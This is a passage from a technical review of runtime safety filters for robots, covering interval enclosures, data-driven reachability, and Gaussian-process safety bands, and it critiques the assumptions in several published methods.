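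On each drone's small onboard computer, a complete filter step most often took 2.5 to 3.0 ms, including about 0.5 ms for the optimisation. Llanes and colleagues ran the control loop at 100 Hz and estimated that 250 Hz was possible. Evaluating h at the corners of the box takes the most computation, and with eight variables there are 256 corners. A third drone in the same plane would increase the number of variables to 13 and the number of corners to 8,192.

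In the flight, the main controller, which was conventional rather than learned, directed both drones towards the same point, where they would have collided. The filter kept them a safe distance apart, and Ψ fell gradually towards zero but stayed positive. Motion-capture cameras measured the drones' positions far more accurately than most robots can outside a laboratory.

The flight shows that the computation is fast enough, but it is weak evidence for the enclosure. Llanes and colleagues assumed that the unknown horizontal acceleration was at most 0.0000005 m/s² and the vertical at most 0.0001 m/s². They relate the limit on roll disturbances mainly to a centre of gravity slightly out of line with the thrust, but they report no measurements behind these figures. A draught that pushes a 700-gram drone with a force equal to the weight of a one-gram object accelerates it by 0.014 m/s², almost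 30,000 times the horizontal limit. Although the flight went well, real disturbances almost certainly exceeded the assumed limits, so the theorem did not cover it.

Wider limits might have made the filter unusable, because the backup's damping does little to slow the box's growth. Damping slows the growth only when it acts directly on the velocity, as friction does. A drone has to tilt before it can brake sideways, so its damping acts through the roll angle, which makes the growth faster in the box equations. In a rough calculation near hover, using the published controller settings and the tightest possible decomposition function, the box eventually grows by a factor of about 370 every second. With a horizontal limit of 0.014 m/s², the interval for the distance between the drones would be about 36 cm wide after one second. If both drones simply drifted in draughts within that limit, the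 distance could vary by less than 3 cm over the same second.

Llanes and colleagues used an even looser function, sin(u) + u − û, to bound the sine of the roll angle. It is valid for every angle, but for small angles it gives an interval about three times as wide as necessary. The sine increases between −90 and 90 degrees, so Kay and Kuipers's rule for increasing functions would have given the exact bounds in that range.

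Measurements could supply more realistic limits. In *Trajectory Tracking Runtime Assurance for Systems with Partially Unknown Dynamics*, Cao and Coogan use an embedding system to compute a tube of intervals around a planned path, and a controller can keep the robot inside this tube. They make the tube more accurate by estimating the unknown disturbance at each state from observations, using a statistical method called Gaussian process regression.

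Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, tested a switching filter that uses interval-type predictions. They ran it in simulation and on one-tenth-scale racing cars, with several main controllers, including machine-learned ones. Their program predicts the set of positions the car could reach under the proposed command. If this set touches an obstacle or the predicted positions of another car, the filter switches to a safety controller. Because the prediction follows the proposed command rather than the safety controller's, safety also depends on whether the safety controller can still avoid the obstacle when it takes over. The program also assumes that other cars keep their speed and direction over the short prediction period, which a racing opponent may not do.

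### Neural networks inside the loop

These filters don't need to predict what a learned controller will do, because they check each command as it arrives. But if the backup controller is a neural network, the prediction must include that network. Hobbs and colleagues mention a filter whose backup was a network trained to approximate an optimal controller. Engineers may also want to know which states a learned controller could lead a robot into before they switch it on.

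The rules in Kay and Kuipers's table are enough to bound the output of a simple neural network. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and usually applies an increasing function to the sum, so a program can pass an interval through the network layer by layer. This method, called interval bound propagation, is fast, but it doesn't keep track of how the command depends on the state.

Suppose x' = x + u and the network has learned u = −2x, so the loop is x' = −x and any uncertainty in x shrinks by 63% a second. If a program first bounds the command over the whole interval of states and then treats it as an independent unknown, the width of the interval grows at a rate of three times its own size, or 20-fold every second. The calculation therefore allows for commands that push the wrong way, which this network never produces. If the program instead keeps the command between two sloping lines,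 u = −2x − 0.1 and u = −2x + 0.1, the loop becomes x' = −x with an error of at most 0.1, and the width settles at 0.2. CROWN, a widely used program for analysing networks, produces such sloping bounds.

*Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) uses such bounds to predict where a robot with a barrier filter will go. Because the filter solves an optimisation problem in every cycle, its behaviour is hard to bound directly. The method instead trains a network to imitate the filtered controller, uses an embedding system to bound the closed loop with that network, and widens the result to cover the difference between the network and the real filter.

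Linear bounds within a single time step don't stop the uncertainty from growing over many steps. *Closing the Loop* (2026) combines a fast pass with a more careful one. The fast pass carries a separate interval for each variable from one step to the next. The careful pass bounds each later state by linear functions of the initial state and all the disturbances so far, which preserves the relations between variables and between times. For the frictionless oscillator, these bounds would include the exact relation between the initial and later states, so the uncertainty would rotate instead of growing. The method still needs the fast pass because its intervals determine the range over which the linear bounds must hold.

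Engineers can also build the network so that its output is easy to bound. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) describes networks that are mixed monotone by design. If a function is the difference g − h of two increasing functions, its values over an interval [lo, hi] lie between g(lo) − h(hi) and g(hi) − h(lo). Running the network twice is therefore enough to bound its output, so the approach suits a filter that has only milliseconds to run.

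The enclosure is exact only if the function only rises or only falls. The paper proves that the smallest possible width equals the function's total variation, which is the sum of all its rises and falls. A function that rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0 stays within the interval from 0 to 1, but its total variation is 2, so the best enclosure is twice as wide as necessary. The training method therefore also penalises wide enclosures. The method helps engineers who can train the network from the start, for example as a backup controller or a model of the robot's dynamics, but not those who must enclose a large existing controller. Musau and colleagues noted in 2022 that most methods for analysing networks could not scale to models with millions or billions of parameters.

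## A damaged aircraft: bounds from a single trajectory

The platoon's filter needed a formula for the dynamics before the vehicles moved, but a formula can become wrong during operation. If a collision bends an aircraft's horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that steadies its pitch, data from earlier flights no longer describe how the aircraft flies, and only data recorded since the damage are useful. Djeumou, Vinod and colleagues (2020), in *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems*, designed two algorithms for this situation. DaTaReach computes a set containing all the states the vehicle could reach, and DaTaControl uses that set to choose commands.

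### A cone around each sample

Measurements at a few states limit the dynamics at other states only if the engineer also knows how abruptly the dynamics can change. DaTaReach takes this knowledge in the form of a Lipschitz constant L. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, its values at any two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states.

Suppose the state is a single number x that changes at an unknown rate f(x). The sensors have measured f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 1.4, and the engineer assumes L = 1. At x = 0.5, the first sample allows any rate from 0.5 to 1.5, and the second allows any rate from 0.9 to 1.9. The true rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 0.9 and 1.5. On a graph, each sample is the tip of a double cone that opens to the left and right, and the unknown curve must stay inside every cone.

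Repeating this for all x gives a differential inclusion, a rule that assigns each state a set of possible rates of change instead of a single one. The set is narrow near the samples and wider farther away, whereas the platoon's disturbance interval had the same width everywhere.

A vehicle also responds to commands, so DaTaReach works with x' = f(x) + G(x)u, where both f and G are unknown. The sensors measure only the sum, so the program has to work out how much comes from each part. Suppose the cones from earlier samples put f between 0 and 2 and G between 0.5 and 1.5 at the present state. The command is u = 2, and the measured rate is 4.5, accurate to 0.1. The command contributes at most 3, so f is at least 4.4 − 3 = 1.4. Since f is at most 2, the command contributes at least 2.4, which puts G between 1.2 and 1.5. These narrower ranges tighten the cones at the other samples too, so the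 program goes through the data repeatedly until the ranges stop changing.

If u had been zero, the same reading would have given f to within 0.1 but provided no information about G. The vehicle therefore has to vary its commands to learn their effects. Djeumou and colleagues suggest moving one control at a time.

### From possible rates to possible states

To work out where the vehicle could be after a short time step, DaTaReach first finds a rough box that the state cannot leave during the step. In the example, the state starts at 0.5, where the rate is at most 1.5. Within a distance r of the start, the rate is at most 1.5 + r. In 0.1 s the state can therefore move at most 0.1 × (1.5 + r), and r = 0.167 is just large enough to contain that movement. With a step of one second or more, no r would be large enough. *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Smooth Systems from Limited Data* (2020), the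 earlier conference paper by Djeumou and colleagues, only required the step to be small enough. The later version gives an explicit limit, which was 0.123 s for their simulated unicycle, and they used 0.1 s.

The second stage is a Taylor expansion, which adds the starting position, the initial rate times the time, and half the acceleration times the time squared. The acceleration is the slope of f times the rate. The slope lies between −1 and 1, and the rate in the rough box is at most 1.67, so after 0.1 s the last term is at most 0.008 in either direction. The state then lies between 0.582 and 0.658, and the next step starts from that interval.

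Djeumou and colleagues call any further knowledge "side information". It can be a known part of the equations, a range for the rates in some region, an algebraic constraint on the state, the fact that one variable doesn't affect another, or monotonicity. If f is increasing, its slope lies between 0 and 1 instead of between −1 and 1, and DaTaReach uses this narrower range in the acceleration term. An increasing f must also lie between 1 and 1.4 everywhere between the two samples, and an engineer can give DaTaReach that range as a bound on the rates.

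| Knowledge used, besides the two samples | State after 0.1 s |
|---|---|
| L = 1 | 0.582 to 0.658 |
| L = 1, and f increasing, applied to the slope only | 0.590 to 0.658 |
| L = 1, and f increasing, applied to the slope and the rates | 0.600 to 0.647 |

### A false constant that fits the data

These bounds depend on L. If the true constant is 3, the valid range for f(0.5) is −0.1 to 2.5, not 0.9 to 1.5. The true function might rise to 2.5 at x = 0.5 and fall back to 1.4 at x = 1. A system with those dynamics would be at 0.72 after 0.1 s, well outside the computed interval.

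The engineer could not have seen the problem in the data, because the slope between the two samples is 0.4, which is consistent with both L = 1 and L = 3. Two samples can refute a Lipschitz constant if the slope between them is steeper than it allows, just as a reading outside an envelope refutes the envelope. But no finite number of samples can confirm the constant, because the function may be steeper somewhere between them.

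Estimating the constant from the same data makes the problem worse. The obvious estimate is the steepest slope between any two samples. Without noise, this slope never exceeds the true constant and is usually smaller. In the example it is 0.4, which makes the two cones meet at a single point, so the program would report that f(0.5) is exactly 1.2. Djeumou and colleagues allow such estimates but accept that they weaken the guarantees.

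If f is increasing, f(0.5) lies between 1 and 1.4 whatever the value of L, because this range uses only the direction of change, as the bounding curves of Kay and Kuipers did. Outside the samples, monotonicity gives only one of the two limits. At x = 2, f is at least 1.4, but its upper limit still depends on L and is 2.4 if L is 1 and 4.4 if L is 3. With several state variables, bounding f on both sides at a point requires one sample that is lower than the point in every variable and another that is higher in every variable, and a single flight may not provide such a pair.

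A constant can also come from physics. A wheeled vehicle's speeds in the x and y directions are its forward speed multiplied by the cosine and sine of its heading, and these functions never have a slope steeper than 1. Damage does not change that geometry, but it does change the aerodynamic forces on a tail, which are the part of the model that the method is meant to learn.

### Choosing a command

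DaTaControl plans one step ahead. It describes the reachable set as a function of the command, simplifies that function to make it linear in the command, and searches for the command that minimizes an objective, such as the squared distance from a target. Because the reachable set can contain many possible next states, the program needs a rule for which one to use.

Djeumou and colleagues offer two rules for choosing a command: the optimistic rule uses the best state in the set, and the idealistic rule uses a chosen point inside it. Suppose a command u is added to the rate in the example, and the target for the next step is 0.7. Ignoring the small acceleration term, the next state lies between 0.59 + 0.1u and 0.65 + 0.1u. Under the optimistic rule, every command from 0.5 to 1.1 is equally good, since each could bring the state to 0.7. Under the idealistic rule with the midpoint, the best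 command is 0.8.

If there is a wall at 0.72, a safety filter must use the worst state in the set, so it allows commands only up to 0.7. The idealistic command could take the vehicle to 0.73, and the largest optimistic one to 0.76. Djeumou and colleagues mention a pessimistic rule that would minimise the worst-case cost, but they don't develop it. DaTaControl thus uses the enclosure to help steer the vehicle towards a target, not to limit where it may go, and has no separate learned controller for the enclosure to override.

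The enclosure does provide a bound on performance. For quadratic costs, Djeumou and colleagues prove that the command's cost differs from the best possible by at most an amount that shrinks as the reachable set narrows. They also bound the amount of computation. For an aircraft with five state variables and two commands, their formula gives about 4,700 arithmetic operations with ten samples, excluding the final optimisation. With 1,000 samples, or ten seconds of flight at 100 samples a second, it gives about 296,000, so a program running for a long time would have to discard old samples.

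### Three simulated vehicles

Djeumou and colleagues tested DaTaControl in simulation on a unicycle, a quadrotor and a damaged aircraft. Each test began with ten samples from a random trajectory. They compared the method with four others: SINDYc, which searches a library of formulas for one that fits the data; DeePC, which plans directly from recorded trajectories; C2Opt, which assumes the cost changes smoothly; and CGP-LCB, which models the cost with a Gaussian process.

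The unicycle had to drive to the origin. DaTaControl got there in fewer steps than the other methods, while SINDYc got stuck nearby. On the quadrotor, DaTaControl reached a horizontal speed of 5 and a height of 8, while SINDYc and CGP-LCB failed to control the horizontal speed. Djeumou and colleagues report that DaTaControl was three to five orders of magnitude faster than the baselines and needed at most a third as many interactions with the vehicle. Its advantage was smaller against DeePC on an aircraft with linear dynamics, where it was two orders of magnitude faster, more accurate with little data, and equally accurate with a lot.

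Djeumou and colleagues took a linear model of a Boeing 747 about to land and added nonlinear terms to its pitch equation to imitate damage to the stabiliser. One of these terms makes the effect of thrust on the pitch rate vary more than 20-fold, between 0.044 and 1.044, as the vertical speed changes. The task was to bring the pitch angle to 5. DaTaControl did this with and without measurement noise, while SINDYc and DeePC failed when there was noise.

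These are good results from a tenth of a second of data, but the simulated aircraft was easier to control than a real one. The controller's objective included only the pitch angle, so it was free to lose height or speed. Thrust changes instantly in the model, whereas a jet engine takes seconds to respond. The sensors measured both the state and its rate of change to within 0.01. Djeumou and colleagues note that engineers usually obtain the rates by differentiating the state measurements. Doing this with two readings taken 0.01 s apart could give an error of up to 2 in the rate, 200 times the assumed limit.

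The Lipschitz constants, which Djeumou and colleagues call loose, were also closer to the true values than anyone could expect after real damage. The published equations give a true value of 1 for the unicycle's heading, where they used 1.1, and 0.8 for the quadrotor's thrust, where they used 0.9. For the damaged thrust term in the aircraft, they used exactly the true value, 0.5. Another damage term becomes steeper as the vertical speed grows, so the constant of 4 for the pitch equation stops being a valid bound once that speed deviates by more than about 26 in the model's units. The experiments therefore show how well the method works when someone supplies nearly correct constants, but they do not test constants that are too small.

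Using DaTaReach as a safety filter for this aircraft would require more than the pessimistic rule. A filter has to predict a whole recovery manoeuvre, not just 0.01 s, and boxes computed from Lipschitz constants grow quickly. The constants limit the size of a slope but not its sign, so the program cannot distinguish a force that pulls the aircraft back to level flight from one that pushes it away. In a rough calculation with the published constants, ignoring the commands and assuming a sample at the centre of the box at every moment, the box grows by about 5% in one step but 160-fold in a second. A filter would also need a manoeuvre known to work on the damaged aircraft.

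### All the models that fit the data

Other researchers have used enclosures of this kind as filters on policies trained by reinforcement learning. They mostly build on *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (Alanwar, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which starts with linear systems, where no Lipschitz constant is needed. In these systems, the next state is a fixed matrix times the current state and command, plus noise within known limits. The method encloses all the matrices that could have produced the data instead of fitting one, much as SQUID kept all the models consistent with its readings.

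Suppose the next state equals a times the present one, plus noise of at most 0.1 in either direction. The state goes from 1 to 0.85 in one measurement and from 2 to 1.55 in another. The first measurement puts a between 0.75 and 0.95, and the second puts it between 0.725 and 0.825, so the exact range is 0.75 to 0.825. The basic method fits a by least squares and lets both noise values vary independently within their limits, which gives 0.73 to 0.85. This range is wider because it includes pairs of noise values that are inconsistent with any single a. A second version excludes such pairs but needs more computation. The program then multiplies the set of matrices by the set of present states to get the set of next states. It stores these sets as zonotopes, which are quick to add and to multiply by a matrix.

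This approach can also use side information, such as limits on individual entries of the matrix. For nonlinear systems, it needs a Lipschitz constant, as did Alanwar and colleagues' first version of the method, *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes* (2020). In a real experiment, their 2021 paper compared the predicted sets with those from conventional system identification. The experiment did not test a filter on a learned policy.

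### Filtering a policy while it learns

Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, put such a filter around a neural network that was still learning to navigate. In each cycle, the network proposes a plan of several commands. The filter computes the plan's reachable set and checks whether the set touches an obstacle. If it does, the filter changes the commands step by step in the direction that moves the set away from the obstacle. Every accepted plan must end with the robot stopped. If the filter finds no safe plan in time, the robot carries out the rest of the last accepted plan, including its stop. The safety proof is by induction, like the proof of Hsu and colleagues' general result.

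To bound a nonlinear robot's behavior, the program fits a linear model around the present state and command and records the model's largest errors at the data points. It adds a margin to cover states between those points. The margin equals the Lipschitz constant times half the covering radius, which is the maximum allowed distance from any state-command pair to the nearest sample. Using one constant for all state variables made the sets too large, so Selim and colleagues estimated a separate constant for each.

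They ran the filter on four simulated robots, with 500 samples per robot from random driving in an empty space. The table compares the learning algorithm with and without the filter.

| Simulated robot | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot | 48% | 0% |
| Quadrotor | 59% | 0% |
| Point mass following a circle | 11.4% | 0% |
| Hexarotor in wind | 63% | 0% |

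The filter did not make the robots less successful. With it, the Turtlebot reached its goal in 57% of episodes, up from 42%, and the quadrotor in 76%, up from 54%. The filtered Turtlebot never crashed, so it ran out of time in the other 43% of episodes. Two other safety methods also had no collisions on the first three robots, but on the hexarotor their collision rates were 2% and 7%.

The computation for the hexarotor took an average of 72 ms on a desktop computer, with a standard deviation of 35 ms. If the hexarotor planned ten times a second, as the quadrotor did, some cycles probably exceeded the available 100 ms. The filter allows for this because the robot can always continue its last safe plan, but frequent timeouts would make the robot stop more often.

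The theorem behind the filter assumes that the Lipschitz constants and covering radius are valid, but Selim and colleagues estimated the constants from the 500 samples. They found this amount of data sufficient in practice and left a formal analysis for later. It is little data for the purpose, because the point mass has two velocities and two commands that matter, and 500 samples spread evenly over four dimensions give fewer than five values in each. The wide gaps do no harm for the point mass because its dynamics are linear. A robot whose tyres suddenly lose grip at a certain speed could behave quite differently between two samples, and the absence of collisions in simulation doesn't rule this out.

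The data must also represent the robot as it is now. Selim and colleagues collected the hexarotor's samples in the same steady wind as the test, and left updating the data during operation to future work. The theorem would therefore not cover a robot damaged after data collection, which is the case Djeumou and colleagues designed DaTaReach to handle. Adding new samples alone would not be enough, because the set would still contain the old ones, which describe the undamaged robot.

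The filter also assumes fixed obstacles, accurate perception and noise within a known zonotope. For Gaussian noise, the engineer can use a zonotope that contains it with a chosen probability, but the guarantee is then statistical. A related method, *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2022), also relies on a noise zonotope and a failsafe manoeuvre. For the failsafe manoeuvre, Selim and colleagues' Turtlebot brakes for 0.6 s and stays where it is. An aircraft would normally fly in a circle as its backup, but a damaged one may no longer be able to. A filter could not rely on this backup unless the few samples collected since the damage were enough to establish that the aircraft can still hold the circle.

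## A quadrotor: statistical bounds learned from flight data

A statistical model estimates which values the dynamics are likely to take between two samples, whereas a Lipschitz constant sets a hard limit on those values. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) built a safety filter on such a statistical model in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. They tested it on a quadrotor that was learning to fly up and down indoors, at times only 10 cm above the floor.

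The filter's model covers only vertical flight. The state x consists of the altitude and the vertical speed, and the vertical acceleration in m/s² is

k_T·u + k_0 − 9.8 + d(x)

Here u is the thrust command, from 0 to 1. Fisac and colleagues found the constants k_T and k_0 by running the motors with the quadrotor on a scale. The disturbance d(x) stands for every force the rest of the formula leaves out. They assumed it depends on the state but not the command.

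### A likely range for the missing force

In flight, the program measures the acceleration and subtracts the formula's prediction. The difference is a noisy sample of d at the current state. A Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, uses these samples to estimate d at every state, with a standard deviation that measures the estimate's uncertainty.

The estimate depends on the kernel, a function that specifies how closely the values of d at two states are related. Fisac and colleagues used the squared-exponential kernel, a bell curve that falls off with the distance between the states. Suppose that d has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m/s² before any measurement, and that one exact measurement gives 0.8 m/s². One kernel width from the measured state, the estimate is 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.80. At three kernel widths, the estimate is almost zero,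 with a standard deviation of 1.

The enclosure is the band d̄(x) ± zσ(x), where d̄ is the estimate and σ is the standard deviation. With z = 1.96, the band contains d(x) with 95% probability at any single state. This probability assumes a suitable kernel, and the program fits the kernel's height and widths to the flight data. With only a few samples, the fit can be poor and the band too narrow.

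### The safety value

The filter also needs the set of states from which the quadrotor can avoid the floor and the ceiling, however d varies within the band. Fisac and colleagues treat this as a game. The controller tries to keep the quadrotor away from both surfaces, while an opponent picks the worst disturbance in the band. Let l(x) be the distance to the nearer surface. The safety value V(x) is the smallest l that the quadrotor will reach from x if both sides play perfectly.

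Suppose full thrust accelerates the quadrotor upwards at 5 m/s² and the band is ±1.5 m/s² everywhere. The lowest upward acceleration within the band is then 3.5 m/s². At that acceleration, a quadrotor at a height of 1.5 m and falling at 2 m/s drops 2²/(2 × 3.5) = 0.57 m before it stops, so V is 0.93 m. If flight data narrow the band to ±0.5 m/s², V rises to 1.06 m.

Most systems have no such formula, so a program computes V on a grid of states. It starts with V = l and updates every grid point with the rule

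V(x) ← min{ l(x), max over u of min over d of V(x_next) }

where x_next is the state a moment later. It repeats this until the values stop changing. For ever smaller time steps, the rule becomes a differential equation named after Hamilton, Jacobi and Isaacs. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for this quadrotor but a trillion for a robot with six state variables, so engineers approximate V with neural networks for larger robots.

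The filter passes the learned command while V is positive. Otherwise it applies the command that raises V fastest against the worst disturbance. It reads V and this command from stored tables, so the check is quick.

The filter can use V to protect the quadrotor even if the band is partly false. Suppose the band is correct except below 20 cm, and every state with V = 0.3 is at least 30 cm above the floor. If the safety controller takes over when V falls to 0.3, the quadrotor stays above 30 cm and never enters the region where the band is false. Fisac and colleagues prove that the band only has to be correct along one curve of constant V, at any level between zero and the quadrotor's present value. But there is no way to tell in advance which curve that is, so the filter needs a way to detect that the band is becoming unreliable.

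### Losing confidence in the band

Computing a new V takes seconds or minutes, and the filter relies on the old band in the meantime. But new measurements keep updating the Gaussian process, and the filter uses the updated estimate to calculate the probability λ that d at the current state lies inside the old band. If λ drops below a chosen threshold, the safety controller takes over, even if V is well above zero.

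Suppose the old band at some state runs from −0.98 to 0.98, based on a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, so λ starts at 95%. If new measurements nearby move the mean to 0.8 and the standard deviation stays the same, λ falls to 64%. With a threshold of 80%, the filter would intervene even though no measurement has left the band. SQUID and MIMIC, by contrast, reject a model only after the readings are inconsistent with it.

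The local check guarantees only that, with a probability of at least λ, the safety controller keeps V from falling at that moment. The guarantee doesn't cover states further along the recovery. Fisac and colleagues also describe a stronger check that estimates the probability that the band is correct along a whole curve of constant V. The numerical methods available to them could handle only about 25 points at once, so they used the local check in flight.

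### Three flights

The first flight tested only the safety value, with the Gaussian process switched off and the filter using a fixed interval of ±1.5 m/s². The learned controller started with all its weights at zero, so the quadrotor fell. At the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust, and the quadrotor stopped just above the floor. After about 40 seconds the learned controller managed to climb, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed a path that alternated between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m.

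The second flight added the learned band. After 10 seconds of data, the program spent about two seconds computing a new band and a new safe set. The set was too large. The measured disturbances repeatedly came close to the edge of the band, so the local check switched to the safety controller several times, which kept the quadrotor away from the floor. With 20 seconds of data, the program computed a set between the first two in size, and the check caused no further interventions.

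For the third flight, Fisac and colleagues used a lighter quadrotor and a fixed band of ±2 m/s². After 45 seconds, they switched on a fan on the ground, angled slightly upwards. Without the local check, the quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly. With the check, it stayed out of the airflow for the rest of the flight.

The comparison with the fan is the best evidence because it tests the filter outside its assumptions. But the fan's effect grew gradually as the quadrotor descended, so the filter could detect it while there was still height to spare, whereas the cart on the wet floor had no such warning. Fisac and colleagues plot individual flights but don't report how many trials they ran. Motion-capture cameras supplied the quadrotor's position.

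### From one state to all of them

The 95% applies to each state separately, but a recovery passes through many states. If the band's errors at 25 states were independent, the chance that it is correct at all of them would be 0.95²⁵, or 28%. Raising z from 1.96 to 3.08 would bring this back to 95% but make the band 57% wider. Errors at neighbouring states are related, so the real probability is higher than this calculation gives, but the engineer cannot determine how much higher from a pointwise band.

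A uniform bound gives a single probability for the whole function. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the unknown function lies within

μ(x) ± βσ(x)

at every state x, where μ is the Gaussian process's estimate. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, use a typical formula for β, which for one unknown function reads

β = B + σ_n √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

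Here σ_n is the scale of the measurement noise, and γ is the most information that the given number of measurements could provide about the function. If σ_n is 0.1, γ is 10 and δ is 1%, the second term is 0.56. B usually matters more, and the engineer has to supply it.

B is an upper bound on the norm of the unknown function in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This space contains sums of scaled copies of the kernel centred at different states, along with certain limits of such sums. A function's norm measures roughly how large and how wiggly it is. In this example, the band extends 2.56 standard deviations on each side with B = 2, and 10.56 with B = 10.

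The formula therefore assumes that the function belongs to the space, that its norm is at most B, and that extreme noise is no more common than under a Gaussian distribution of known scale. The probability δ accounts only for the noise, so the 1 − δ guarantee no longer applies if B is too small.

Fisac and colleagues don't need the norm bound B, because they treat d as a random draw from the Gaussian process. This assumption is different from a norm bound, but not weaker. A typical draw is too rough to have a finite norm, so a function that satisfies one assumption generally doesn't satisfy the other.

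### A norm that engineers cannot measure

The norm has little to do with anything an engineer knows about a robot. With the squared-exponential kernel, a bell-shaped disturbance of height 1 in one variable has a norm of 1 if it is exactly as wide as the kernel. At 0.71 times that width its norm is 2.36, and at 0.70 times it has no finite norm, although no flight test could distinguish those two widths.

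Fiedler, Trimpe and colleagues made this criticism of safe Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods that tune a controller on the real machine and try only settings that a Gaussian process rates as safe. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that deriving a bound on the norm from reasonable prior knowledge appears impossible in practically relevant cases. Its simulations show that a bound that is too low easily leads to safety violations. A very high bound makes the band so wide that the program finds no new setting it may try. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) extends the argument to control and finds no way to get a valid bound from typical engineering knowledge. Practitioners often guess the bound instead, and *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) states that such heuristics invalidate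 all the safety guarantees.

Data alone cannot establish the norm, because an estimate from a finite number of samples is generally too low. In the example with the norm of 2.36, suppose an engineer measures the disturbance without error at its peak and at one kernel width on either side. The smallest norm of any function that fits the three values is 1.13, less than half the true norm.

Some researchers have responded with better estimates of the norm. *PACSBO* (2024) and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimate it while the program runs. The second paper attaches a statistical guarantee to the estimate and uses the method to tune learned controllers in simulation and on a real inverted pendulum. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* infers the norm from how quickly the approximation error shrinks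 as samples accumulate. These methods improve on guessing, but finite data alone can't bound the norm from above, so any such guarantee has to rest on a further assumption about the unknown function.

In *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026) replace the probabilistic noise model with a hard limit on the noise, which makes the bound deterministic. The unknown function must still belong to the kernel's space. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) speeds up the computation, but its bound needs both B and a limit on the error that the faster method introduces.

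Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, LoSBO, bases safety on a Lipschitz constant and a noise limit, and uses the Gaussian process only to decide which safe setting to try next. A wrong kernel can therefore slow the search but not make it unsafe. Data can't confirm a Lipschitz constant either, but it is easier to defend as the basis for a safety limit because an engineer can relate it to something physical, such as how sharply a force changes with speed.

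### Over a whole flight

The length of time a probability covers matters as much as the set of states it covers. Suppose a filter allows a 0.1% chance of a violation in each step and runs at 50 Hz. A minute has 3,000 steps, so if the steps were independent, the chance of a violation-free minute would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

| Chance of a violation per step | Violation-free minute | Violation-free hour |
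|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | practically 0% |
| 0.001% | 97% | 17% |
| 0.00001% | 99.97% | 98% |

Steps on a real robot are not independent. If the band is false near the floor, it is false on every visit there, while hovering where the band is correct adds no risk of a violation. If all 3,000 steps succeeded or failed together, the chance of a violation-free minute would be 99.9%. An engineer who doesn't know how the steps are related can't guarantee any chance above zero, because the 0.1% failure chances of 3,000 steps add up to more than 100%.

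A uniform bound avoids this problem when the unknown function stays the same. If the band is correct everywhere, the filter's proof holds at every step, so δ applies to the whole flight, however long it lasts. This doesn't extend to fresh random disturbances, because each new gust has another chance of being extreme.

In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) apply a similar guarantee to a controller that engineers keep retraining in simulation. Their method, Dejavu, tests each new version before deployment, using data that a safe older controller has collected on the real system. With high probability, every version that passes is safe, no matter how many updates there are or how inaccurate the simulator is. But the method works with constrained Markov decision processes, in which safety usually means that a cost stays below a limit on average,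 so a version that meets this standard can still fail on a particular run.

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) also tests controllers before deployment. In simulation, its controllers had safe operating regions 6 times as large as those of control-theoretic methods on a cart-pole and 224 times as large on a quadrotor. The controllers then worked on the physical machines, including under disturbances. Such tests can reduce how often a runtime filter has to act, but they cannot correct a command when conditions change after deployment.

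### Gathering data when no command passes

If the band is wide, a barrier filter may find no command that passes. Most methods then rely on a backup controller, but Capone and colleagues use the time before the robot reaches the edge of the safe set to learn which command works.

For each command, the Gaussian process gives a lower and an upper limit on the rate of change of the barrier function h. The filter passes a command only if its lower limit satisfies the barrier condition with a small margin. If no command meets this condition, the program applies the one with the highest upper limit, measures the result and updates the model.

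Suppose h may fall at a rate of at most 0.2. The model predicts a rate of change between −1 and 0.5 for hard braking and between −0.5 and 0.1 for light braking, so neither passes the filter. The program tries hard braking because it has the better best case. If the measurement narrows the range for hard braking to between 0.2 and 0.4, the filter can pass it from then on. If the range becomes −0.9 to −0.7, h has fallen in the meantime, but the program can now rule out hard braking.

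Capone and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this search ends before the robot leaves the safe set. They first show that a finite number of measurements, N, is enough to find a passing command. The state can change only at a limited speed, so h can fall only by a limited amount while the program collects them. If each measurement is quick enough, the total fall is smaller than the margin at the start. The printed formula for the sampling time has its inequality reversed, but the text makes clear that measurements must come quickly.

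The method needs no prior model of the dynamics and no backup controller, but it needs B, a limit on how fast the state can change, and a barrier function valid for the unknown robot. An engineer who knows nothing about the dynamics would struggle to supply that barrier function, because its validity depends on what the motors can do.

The tests simulated a quadrotor and a car with cruise control. Both stayed safe in the plotted runs. The program had to search often at first, but a passing command was always available after about six seconds for the car and two for the quadrotor. The sampling time was 0.00001 s, or 100,000 measurements a second, far faster than an ordinary flight controller. The quadrotor's thrust acceleration could reach 15,000, which would be about 1,500 times gravity if the unit is m/s². In batches of 100 runs, some failed at lower sampling rates, though fewer than when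 the program tried random commands. The theorem is an advance on having no answer when the filter finds no command, but these tests don't show whether a physical robot could sample fast enough.

### Filters on learned neural-network models

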